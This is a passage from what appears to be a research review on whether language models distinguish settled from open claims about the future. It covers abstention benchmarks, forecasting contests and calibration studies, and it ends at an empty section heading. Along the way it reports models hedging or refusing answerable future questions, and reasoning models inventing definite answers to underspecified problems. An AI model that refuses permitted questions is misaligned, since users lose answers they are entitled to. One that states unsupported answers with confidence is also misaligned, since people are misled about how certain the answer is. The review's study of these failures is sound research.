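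Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 openings with endings of increasing strangeness. "Baking a cake inside", for example, could end with "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh", which they call inconceivable because it makes no literal sense in any world. They measured how unexpected each ending was by its *surprisal*:

S(ending | opening) = −log P(ending | opening)

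Averaging surprisal over the tokens of each ending kept longer endings from automatically scoring higher. In three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, average surprisal rose from probable endings to improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate these four groups, so the models had learned more than which words occur together.

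People broadly agreed with the order, rating the likelihood of improbable events at 46 on average and impossible events at 5, on a scale from 0 to 100. But when they sorted the events into categories, their answers matched the researchers' labels only 63% of the time for impossible events and 55% for improbable ones. The right answers are therefore less certain here than in the stories about boxes.

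*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using some words that fitted the topic of the sentence and others that did not. It compared pairs of sentences that differed in one word and counted how often a model gave the higher probability to the sentence that described a possible event. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...", a patient or a guest could have made the discovery, while a medication or a stamp could not. But "medication" fits the topic much better than "guest". The table uses this example and gives the results for Llama 3 8B on 154 sets of English sentences. Random guessing would give 50%.

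| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Possible sentence got the higher probability |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% |
| patient | stamp | 96% |
| guest | stamp | 79% |
| patient | medication | 76% |
| guest | medication | 31% |

In the last row, the model preferred the impossible sentence more than two-thirds of the time. Every model in the study scored between 17% and 43% on these English pairs, where chance is 50%, and none scored above chance on a similar set in Mandarin. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, no model at any size rose above chance on this comparison during training, though the larger ones improved on all the other comparisons.

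The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3 8B. Michaelov and colleagues' impossible events are not more subtle, either. They involve objects doing things that only people or animals can do, which other researchers class as inconceivable. In Hu and colleagues' study, inconceivable endings had the highest surprisal.

The results most likely differ because of the choice of sentences. Hu and colleagues did not make a word's fit with the topic compete with whether it was possible. An airfryer and a freezer both belong in a kitchen, so neither has a clear advantage. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used impossible words that fitted the topic better than the possible ones. When the possible word fitted better, as with "patient" and "stamp", Llama 3 8B was right 96% of the time. The scoring method may also have contributed, because averages can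 be in the right order even when many individual pairs are not. However, Hu and colleagues report that most comparisons within their items followed the same order.

A sentence's probability thus reflects both how plausible the event is and how well the words go together, and the second can outweigh the first. The models may still contain better information than these probabilities suggest. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that the internal activations of models with at least 2 billion parameters sorted such sentences, including the misleading ones, more reliably than the probabilities did.

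Familiar word combinations could seriously distort the probabilities a model gives to claims about real events. "Argentina won the 2026 World Cup" is settled and false, but it is a more familiar combination of words than "Norway will win the 2030 World Cup", which is open. A model that relied on familiarity would give the false claim the higher probability. Neither study included pairs like this, because the impossible events in both were impossible at any date, whereas an Argentine victory was possible until the final ended.

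Michaelov and colleagues also tested only base models, which have had no training in conversation. A current chat model would presumably answer that medication can't discover a cure. Their result is a warning against using sentence probabilities to measure what a model treats as possible, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would answer a user.

### Keeping tense and openness apart

None of these experiments varies whether a claim is settled or contingent while keeping its tense the same. If the two change together, a model can get the right answer from the verb alone. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found this flaw in a test of whether models decline questions that nobody can answer in advance, such as whether the price of Bitcoin will rise. Every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and none of the answerable ones did, so a model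 could have earned a perfect score by declining every question with that word.

Aggarwal therefore built another set of questions in which some of the answerable ones are also about the future and contain "will". This set tests whether a model answers or declines, but tests of how a model words its answer need the same precaution. In the stories about Hannah, "know" is never the correct verb before a clause with "will", so a model could avoid one kind of error by never using "know" before such a clause. A fairer test would include sentences about future events that a speaker can know about, such as "The Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027".

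## Questions about the future that nobody can answer

A language model can answer the question "Which year will the next financial crisis occur?" with a year or with a statement that nobody knows. Researchers call the second response *abstaining*, and since 2023 they have built several datasets to measure how often models abstain when they should. These datasets test whether a model treats some future events as open, but they rarely test whether it also gives a definite answer about future events that are settled.

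### Two datasets from 2023

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) give the question about the financial crisis as an example in *Knowledge of Knowledge*. They showed crowd workers a category with examples and asked them to write a question that has no definite answer and explain why. Three workers then voted on whether the category and explanation were right. The resulting dataset, Known-Unknown Questions, contains 3,437 unknown questions. Of these, 659 (19.2%) are in the category "Future Unknown", which includes questions such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"

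In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 2,858 questions for the SelfAware dataset from websites such as Quora. They kept the 1,032 that three analysts, working separately, all considered unanswerable. They sorted a random 100 of these by hand and found that 15 were about an imagined future, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?"

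A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on a list of unanswerable ones, so both teams added answerable questions, 3,447 for Known-Unknown Questions and 2,337 for SelfAware. They used SimCSE, which measures how similar two sentences are in meaning, to find close matches for the unanswerable questions in three older question collections. But those collections mostly contain questions about facts that a reader could look up on Wikipedia, so the closest match for a question about the next financial crisis might be a question about a past one.

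Both teams scored answers by comparing them with a list of phrases that express uncertainty, such as "It is difficult to predict the future". They summarised the results as an *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* (the share of a model's uncertain answers that were to unknown questions) and recall *R* (the share of unknown questions that got an uncertain answer):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

GPT-4 had the best score of the untrained models on Known-Unknown Questions, at 0.76, while the chat versions of Llama 2 scored between 0.55 and 0.74. On a sample of 100 SelfAware questions, GPT-4 scored 75%, compared with an average of 85% for two human volunteers. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They are also less impressive given that a model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score about 0.67 on Known-Unknown Questions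 and 0.47 on SelfAware.

Even SelfAware's answerable questions are an imperfect control. GPT-4 answered only 43% of them correctly, so "I don't know" would have been the honest response to many of them, but the F1 score would have counted it as a mistake.

These scores combine all the categories, so they do not show whether GPT-4 was better at recognising that the stock market is unpredictable than at recognising that "How do you describe happiness?" has no single answer.

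### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It excludes SelfAware because that dataset's questions have no category labels, but it includes the questions about the future from Known-Unknown Questions. These are grouped under "Answer Unknown" with unsolved scientific problems and a small older set that also has some questions about future events.

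The definition of abstaining covers "I don't know", but also answers that express uncertainty, add caveats or point out a problem with the question. "Spain are slight favourites for 2030, but several teams could win" would probably count, and so would a vague "it's hard to say". The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a useful forecast from an empty hedge.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each answer as abstaining or not. Its classifications matched those of human annotators 88% of the time. But its prompt included the label showing whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have influenced the classifications despite a warning in the prompt that the labels could be wrong.

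One of the future questions is which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Qwen2.5 32B replied that the host "has not been determined yet" and that the International Olympic Committee usually chooses several years ahead. This is a good answer because it explains why the question is still open. The same answer would be wrong for the 2028 Games, because the organisers have already chosen Los Angeles. A test would need both questions to show whether the model's answers depend on the state of the plans or only on how distant the date is.

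The benchmark puts questions about events after a model's training in a separate group, "Stale". Many of these have settled answers that the model doesn't know, whereas the 2050 host is not yet settled. The model should abstain on both groups.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Kirichenko and colleagues report that questions with unknown answers were the only kind that leading models handled well. Even Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of them. The paper discusses future questions only as part of this group, so a model's success with unsolved problems could hide failures on questions about elections or sports. On most datasets, models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

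### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of these models with the ordinary chat models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
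| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training made both models slightly more accurate but cut abstention by 20 and 28 percentage points. Their written reasoning often included doubts. In one example, s1.1 wrote that a problem about a sliding ladder did not give the ladder's length, tried several lengths, and then chose one of the multiple-choice answers without a caveat. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for definite answers.

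Newer models have the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in reasoning versions of Qwen3 and other open models. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT-5.4 abstained less often on robot tasks at higher reasoning effort. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) reports that the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 failed to abstain on just over half of a set of unanswerable questions.

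These later experiments test missing information, not future events. A model that invents the length of a ladder might also invent a World Cup winner, but the two mistakes could have different causes. An exam problem suggests that an answer exists, because such problems normally have one, but a question about 2050 does not.

### Is "unknown" the right label?

Nobody can confidently name the year of the next financial crisis, but someone who knows how often crises happen can give odds for each of the next ten years. These odds would be more useful to a pension fund than "I don't know". The datasets label a question unknown if it has no definite answer, but it is often possible to say something useful about such a question.

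Newer tests often make the same assumption. A labelling guide in *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) classes "Will Stock X crash next month?" as unanswerable because it calls for "speculative forecasting". For most large companies in most months, "very probably not" would be a good answer. One question in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) is whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, which the paper classes as an event with no defensible base rate. But physicists could reasonably call it unlikely, because they have gone so long without confirming one.

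*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) groups questions about future events with questions about nonexistent people and made-up citations, on the grounds that none of them has a correct answer. But a question about who will win next year's election will have a correct answer after the election, unlike a question about an invented person's birthday. Making up a biography is therefore a different kind of mistake from giving a candidate a 60% chance.

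By contrast, *SocietyBench* (2026) has models forecast future events. They give either the date of an event, with the error measured in days, or the probability that something will happen within a certain period. A model that had learned to refuse every "which year" question would do well on Known-Unknown Questions but fail on *SocietyBench*.

Sometimes, though, refusing is better than giving odds. Aggarwal asked 12 leading models from around 2026 whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. When they saw only the question, they gave a probability 6.5% of the time. When they also saw a panel of technical market indicators, they gave one 54% of the time, and those probabilities scored worse than always answering 50%. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had almost the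 same effect as a real one.

But most of these probabilities were still close to 50%. If only those at least 15 points away from 50% count as failures, the failure rate with the full panel falls from 54% to 7.5%. The stricter scoring counts a 52% chance of the share rising as a failure, just as it does a 90% chance, although 52% is barely an overstatement. Aggarwal acknowledges a similar problem with questions about rain ten days ahead. The panel for those questions included a weather model's estimate, so a model that repeated "24%" may have given the best available answer.

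The models also differed greatly from one another. In a follow-up on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, two OpenAI models gave a probability for every open question when they saw the full panel. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 86% of them and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for none. When Aggarwal told models to decide first whether a share-price question was predictable, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and then almost never gave a probability. The models could evidently recognise an open question, but did not always act on that unless the prompt told them to consider whether the question was predictable.

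### Refusing everything about the future

A model that declined every question about the future would get all 659 future items in Known-Unknown Questions right and lose little on the dataset's answerable half, which mostly asks about established facts. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports only how often models refuse SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AbstentionBench avoids this problem by including answerable questions. Including them detects a model that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only questions about the future.

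Aggarwal's control set of 240 questions tests whether a model simply refuses everything about the future. Of these, 48 are about the future but have a definite answer, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour. Another 54 are about the present but nobody can answer them, such as what number a covered die is showing. A model that refuses everything about the future would decline the first group and answer the second. A 3-billion-parameter model that Aggarwal had trained to decline unpredictable questions answered 96% of the answerable future questions and declined all the unanswerable present ones.

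Of these tests, this one comes closest to separating settled claims about the future from open ones, but the model was small and had been trained on similar puzzles, and the leading models were not tested on it. When the prompt left no room for reasoning, the trained model declined to answer only 20–28% of the unanswerable questions about the present. As with the covered coin, the test also cannot show whether a model distinguishes a covered die from one that nobody has thrown yet, because declining to answer is correct for both.

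Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, ask models to give a reason for abstaining. A model should write "Data Uncertain" if the question has no single answer, or "Model Uncertain" if an answer exists but the model can't work it out. These labels could separate a question about the 2030 World Cup winner from one about the 2026 winner. However, the researchers took their general-knowledge "Data Uncertain" questions from SelfAware, and most of these questions are not about the future.

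The 18 models tested, mostly from 2024 and 2025, were better at identifying questions with no single answer than questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. On general knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72% for "Data Uncertain" and 29% for "Model Uncertain". The 72% is modest, because a model that always answered "Data Uncertain" would get 67% for that label.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses a grading rule that comes closer to testing wording. The grader treats a certain date as the present. It accepts claims that a later event is "scheduled", "planned" or "expected" if people could have known this by that date, and rejects claims that the event has already happened. This separates plans from results, but it does not check whether the model uses a confident "will" for an eclipse and a weaker phrase for an election.

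### Which hypotheses these tests can rule out

Results on questions with unknown answers are evidence against the strongest version of the first hypothesis, that models generally state open outcomes as facts. By 2024, leading models usually said they could not answer such questions if they were short and obviously speculative. Aggarwal's experiments show that newer models are less cautious when a prompt contains impressive-looking data, although the probabilities they gave often stayed near 50%.

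The tests are also evidence that most models don't hedge everything, because they answered ordinary factual questions without abstaining. But the tests can't rule out that models hedge on every question about the future. A model that did so would correctly say that nobody knows who will host the 2050 Olympics, but it might say the same about the 2028 Olympics, which have already been awarded to Los Angeles.

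## Forecasts scored against what happened

In a forecasting test, a model must give a probability for an event, such as a candidate winning an election, and researchers later compare it with the result. A model that separates near-settled outcomes from open ones should give probabilities close to 0% or 100% for near-settled outcomes and middling probabilities for open ones, and events should happen about as often as those probabilities imply. Few questions in these tests are strictly settled. The nearest substitute is a question whose price on a betting market is close to 0% or 100%, because bettors treat the outcome as almost certain.

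### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares models with *superforecasters*, people who have repeatedly beaten the crowd in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks, it sets 500 new yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any training data.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two kinds of question. A program writes the 250 *dataset questions* from sources such as share prices, inflation figures and Wikipedia. One asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The 250 *market questions* come from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

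The institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty, because forecasters answer different sets of questions. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131. By extending this trend, Bastani and colleagues expected models to match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

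Models seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind have accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on market questions. These systems can search for news and combine several forecasts, so the result applies to the best available software rather than to an ordinary chatbot.

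### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) rejects the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Research has found that teams forecast better than individuals.

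The institute had already listed the age of the human scores among its caveats, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That round would update the human scores, but it would address the point about teamwork only if the forecasters can work together.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that models may copy market prices. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, the prompt for a market question includes a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues themselves reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

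*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by copying the market price given in the prompt. ForecastBench's index gives a perfect forecaster 100 and one who always says 50% a score of 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored about 71. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored a point higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

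Cassi scored better than the market price, which is some evidence that its system adds information of its own. For most other entries, a good score on market questions is weak evidence of the model's own ability, because the model may be repeating the price. If it repeats a price of 97% for one event and 52% for another, the bettors, not the model, have separated the near-settled event from the open one.

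ForecastBench also runs its own models without giving them the market price. Dominus puts their typical score at 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. Half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. If those prices are about right, a forecaster who gave these questions 5% or 95%, whichever was closer to the price, and gave every other question 50% would score about 61. The models therefore either failed to recognise many near-certain outcomes or lost the benefit through overconfidence on other questions. The first explanation is quite likely, because the models had no access to news.

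Good Judgment gives the US Federal Reserve's interest rate cut in September 2025 as an example of a near-certain outcome. Before the decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and an AI system that the *Financial Times* had tested fell below 90% before converging with the other forecasts. The superforecasters got the best score. But the committee could still have voted the other way, so the claim was contingent, strictly speaking, and one correct forecast can't show that 100% was a better estimate than 93%.

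### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus lets bots enter its contests alongside people. In its spring 2026 Cup, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search finished 33rd in a field of more than 1,100. Many entrants answered only a few questions, so the full field is a weak comparison. Among the 54 who answered at least three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd.

Newer systems have done better. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that by November AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup. Most of them were specialised systems, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had won every quarterly match against bots "by a large margin", but the latest of those matches was in the second quarter of 2025.

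Bots in these tournaments sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one. Several people who built bots for the autumn 2025 contest reported that a bot had submitted a near-certain forecast for this reason. One such mistake can cancel the gains from many good forecasts.

### How sure the models were

KalshiBench, a test by Nel (2025), examines whether models are too confident or too cautious, which accuracy scores don't show. Its 300 questions come from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, and all closed in October or November 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Five leading models of the time answered each question yes or no and gave a number from 0 to 100 for their confidence that the answer was "yes".

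Nel reports expected calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and concludes that reasoning makes calibration worse. The GPT-5.2 figure is almost certainly misleading. That model answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 95" meant a 95% chance of "no", but the calibration error treats it as a 95% chance of "yes". DeepSeek-V3.2 often made the same mistake, and Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 made it in part. Claude mostly followed the instructions.

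The table avoids the problem with a simpler comparison between each model's average confidence in its own answers and the share of those answers that were right. It also shows how often each model was wrong when it was more than 90% confident.

| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points | Wrong when over 90% confident | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% | 0.120 |
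| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% | 0.284 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% | 0.297 |

All five models were still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. The most worrying result is the error rates at high confidence, where a calibrated forecaster would be wrong less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 35% of all questions and on 28% of those where it was nearly certain, so its near-certainty was only weak evidence that it was right.

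Claude's forecasts were too certain at both extremes, though these groups are small. Of the 36 events it gave less than a 10% chance, 7 happened. Of the 20 it gave more than a 90% chance, 14 happened. Between 20% and 60%, its probabilities had little relation to how often events happened. About a third happened whether Claude had given them 25% or 57%.

Murphy's formula for splitting the Brier score turns this into a measure of resolution. Claude's resolution is about 0.034, while a forecaster who knew every result would score 0.241, the highest possible value on these questions. Few papers publish resolution for language models, but *CHAIN* (2026) reports 0.028 for a model that forecasts directly and 0.047 for its own more elaborate method. The questions differ, so the figures don't rank the systems, but all three are low, which means the models separated likelier events from less likely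 ones only weakly.

An earlier benchmark is less useful here. In *Introducing FORECAST*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 2,256 questions from Metaculus and tested models from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, which are now mainly of historical interest. They found no consistent link between accuracy and calibration. GPT-2 XL and an instruction-trained version of OLMo both got about two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions right, but their calibration scores were 0.45 and 0.38 (lower is better).

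FORECAST scores confidence against the crowd's, using a formula that compresses the scale. If *P* is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that occurred, the target for a yes-or-no question is

target = σ((ln *P* − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). The target is 0.50 when the crowd was evenly split and only 0.73 when it was certain. A model that correctly gave 100% to a settled event would therefore lose points for overconfidence. Whatever else FORECAST measures, it can't reward a model for giving extreme odds to near-settled outcomes.

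### Near-certain questions and toss-ups

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) comes closest to comparing near-settled questions with open ones. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between each market's opening and close. The models could search the web for pages published before the forecast date, but could not see the market price. The researchers grouped the forecasts by how strongly the price favored one outcome at that time.

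They scored each model with the *Brier skill score*, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the market's. A positive score means the model beat the market, and −1 means its error was twice the market's. The table shows the strongest model, the weakest model on the near-certain markets, and two others.

| Model | Price under 10% or over 90% | 10–30% or 70–90% | 30–40% or 60–70% | 40–60% |
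|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.69 | −0.19 | +0.07 | +0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.07 | −0.43 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.83 | −0.37 | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| Intellect-3 | −1.68 | −0.63 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Seven of the ten models beat the market on toss-ups, but all ten did much worse than the market when its forecast was nearly certain. The skill score exaggerates this contrast because it divides by the market's Brier score, which is smaller for near-certain events. If the market rightly gives an event 95%, its expected Brier score is 0.0475. A model that is ten points off has an expected score 0.01 higher, which lowers its skill score by 0.21. The same error on an even chance lowers it by 0.04.

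Arithmetic doesn't explain all of it, however. Dominus used differences instead of ratios on 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts and found the same pattern: forecasters did best against the market where its price was closest to 50%. Claude's errors on the near-certain markets were also often large. In 81 of 254 forecasts, it was more than 20 points away from the market price, and the market was right in about four out of five of those.

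Even a strong model from late 2025 often gave middling odds to outcomes that bettors considered almost decided, or leaned the wrong way. Lee and colleagues publish only point estimates, and the 254 forecasts include repeats on the same markets, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

Missing information explains much of this better than a general tendency to avoid extreme probabilities. All ten models did worst or nearly worst just before a market closed, when its price reflected the latest news. Web search also helped every model most, or nearly most, at that point. If a model has no information that a candidate has withdrawn, middling odds are reasonable even though the outcome is practically settled.

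Search helped all ten models forecast sport and economic data, but made seven of them worse at politics. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on political questions without search, but its skill score fell to −0.48 when it could search, possibly because it found plenty of commentary and few facts.

False memories of past results seem to harm forecasts more than missing ones do. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.5, two Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on past and future questions from Polymarket. For each forecast, they found the ten most similar past questions and checked whether the model remembered the results. Squared error was about 0.20 higher when the model misremembered all ten results than when its memories were partly correct, and about 0.07 higher when it remembered none. The study can't show that false memories caused the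 bad forecasts, since thin training data on a subject could produce both. But it suggests that a model forecasts better when it treats a past result as settled but unknown than when it fills in the wrong one.

### Prices far from the closing date

Market prices are themselves an imperfect guide to which outcomes are nearly settled. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) estimates the slope by which the log-odds of prices must be multiplied to match what later happened. A slope of 1 means that prices need no adjustment. The slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market resolved and 1.32 more than a month ahead. At a slope of 1.32, with no other correction, events priced at 80% would happen about 86% of the time, so prices that far ahead are too close to 50%.

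Interest is one reason a contract's price can be lower than the event's probability. A contract that will certainly pay $1 in two years is worth only about 91 cents today to someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) therefore warns that the same price can imply different probabilities depending on how far off the event is. A model that correctly gave 99% to a settled event in 2029 might look overconfident next to the market. This affects tests that treat prices as the right answer, including part of Bhaskara and colleagues' study, but not the ForecastBench or KalshiBench results, which compare forecasts with outcomes.

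### Favourites at the 2026 World Cup

Football matches are a good example of open events, and forecasts of them can be compared with bookmakers' odds. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) covers four AI agents' forecasts for all 104 matches of the tournament. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. About a day before each match, they searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team and for a draw after 90 minutes.

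The agents rightly gave middling odds, close to the bookmaker's. The correlation was at least 0.97 for every agent, even Gemini, which mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its forecasts. None of the four beat the bookmaker's Brier score of 0.469, though the best came within 0.002. This version of the score adds up the errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one-third would score 0.667.

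Ding and colleagues list eight matches in which all four agents wrongly backed the favourite. In four of them, the favourite drew after 90 minutes and lost on penalties, as Germany did. The others included Norway's win over Brazil and Spain's over France. The list probably covers only the knockout rounds. All four agents made the same pick in 96 of the 104 matches, and Gemini was wrong about 36 times, so the agents must have shared at least 28 misses over the whole tournament.

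The twenty-eight shared misses don't prove overconfidence, because favourites sometimes lose. Before the Brazil match, one agent gave Brazil 55%, a draw 25% and Norway 20%. Norway won 2–1, but a 20% chance should come up one time in five, so the forecast may have been exactly right. The agent would have been overconfident only if, over many matches, the teams it gave 55% won clearly less often than that.

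At this World Cup, all four agents were *underconfident*, meaning that their picks were right more often than their forecasts implied. GPT-5.5 picked the right result in 68% of matches, while its calibration error implies that it gave its picks an average chance of about 57%. At that rate it would have missed about 45 matches, but it missed 33.

Favourites at this tournament did better than the bookmaker expected, too. Those with odds near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78% of the time. Anyone who followed the odds would have looked too cautious, so a lucky month for strong teams could explain the result. The agents also shared their sources and most of their picks, which makes them closer to one forecaster than to four.

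After each match, the researchers gave the agents the score and asked what they had missed. For 62% of the wrong picks, the agents named the underdog's well-organised defence. Some of those explanations may be right, but they make an upset sound like something better research would have predicted. The way the agents explained results had no visible effect on their odds, which stayed close to the bookmaker's.

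Alexander says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. That miss alone could be bad luck, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but bad luck is a poor explanation for forecasts that are too low year after year.

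### Drifting towards 50%, or too sure?

Researchers have reported several opposing biases in models' forecasts. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that models of the time tended to predict that most events would not happen. Such predictions are often correct because most questions in these datasets resolve to "no", but they require no skill.

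Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, report that models hedge towards 50%. A model may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%, and 95% to one that is certain, with the explanation that "unexpected things might happen". The researchers suspect the cause is training on human ratings, which may reward cautious answers. Their system searches the news, combines several forecasts, and pushes the result away from 50%. It matched superforecasters on ForecastBench.

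The push multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a constant:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = √3 × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The adjustment turns 60% into 67%, 85% into 95% and 95% into 99.4%, and leaves 50% unchanged. If models' forecasts are too close to 50%, the adjusted forecasts should score better.

A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which shares a researcher with the earlier work, applied the same formula to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The Brier score got 1.7% worse. The change is small, but it counts against the idea that every model's forecasts should be pushed away from 50%. Together with KalshiBench, it suggests that some models' forecasts are already far enough from 50%, or too far.

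The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. With the same KalshiBench questions and prompt, the gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 4.5 points for Claude to 16 for Qwen3.

The way researchers collect forecasts probably also matters. KalshiBench took one answer per question and made the model choose "yes" or "no" before giving a number, which may push the number toward the chosen answer. The World Cup agents had to divide 100% among three outcomes. Alur and colleagues combined several forecasts, and averaging tends to produce moderate numbers because extreme forecasts partly cancel out.

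Individual forecasts are noisy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. The sum of the two was typically off from 100% by about 22 points. Averaging ten forecasts cut the squared error by three-quarters. Someone who asks a chatbot only once may therefore get an extreme number that they would not get if they asked again.

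The mix of questions could also determine whether the same model looks underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a model gives every event a probability of 80%. Its forecasts are 17 points too low on near-settled questions, where 97% of the events happen, and 25 points too high on open questions, where 55% happen. On a benchmark made up mostly of near-settled questions, its forecasts would seem too close to 50%, and on one made up mostly of open questions they would seem overconfident, though the actual fault in both cases is that the model gives the two kinds of question the same odds.

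Real models are better than that, but the *TimeSeek* results and Claude's flat curve between 20% and 60% seem to show a milder form of the same fault. That fault can't fully explain the conflicting reports, since the two tests of the outward push both used ForecastBench questions and still disagreed. Those tests differed in model, period and method, and nobody seems to have varied only the question mix. I suspect weak separation explains more of the conflict than any general tendency toward caution or boldness, at least for single forecasts made without good access to news.

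If so, no fixed formula can solve the problem. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant greater than 1 moves every forecast above 50% closer to 100% without changing their order, so an open event and a nearly settled one that both got 80% still get the same number.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success with a second model that they had trained on past outcomes. It read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then revised the probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. When they gave the second model only the questions and probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. GPT-5.1's reasoning evidently contained useful information about how likely the events were that its stated probabilities did not reflect.

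## Whether a model's hedges match its confidence

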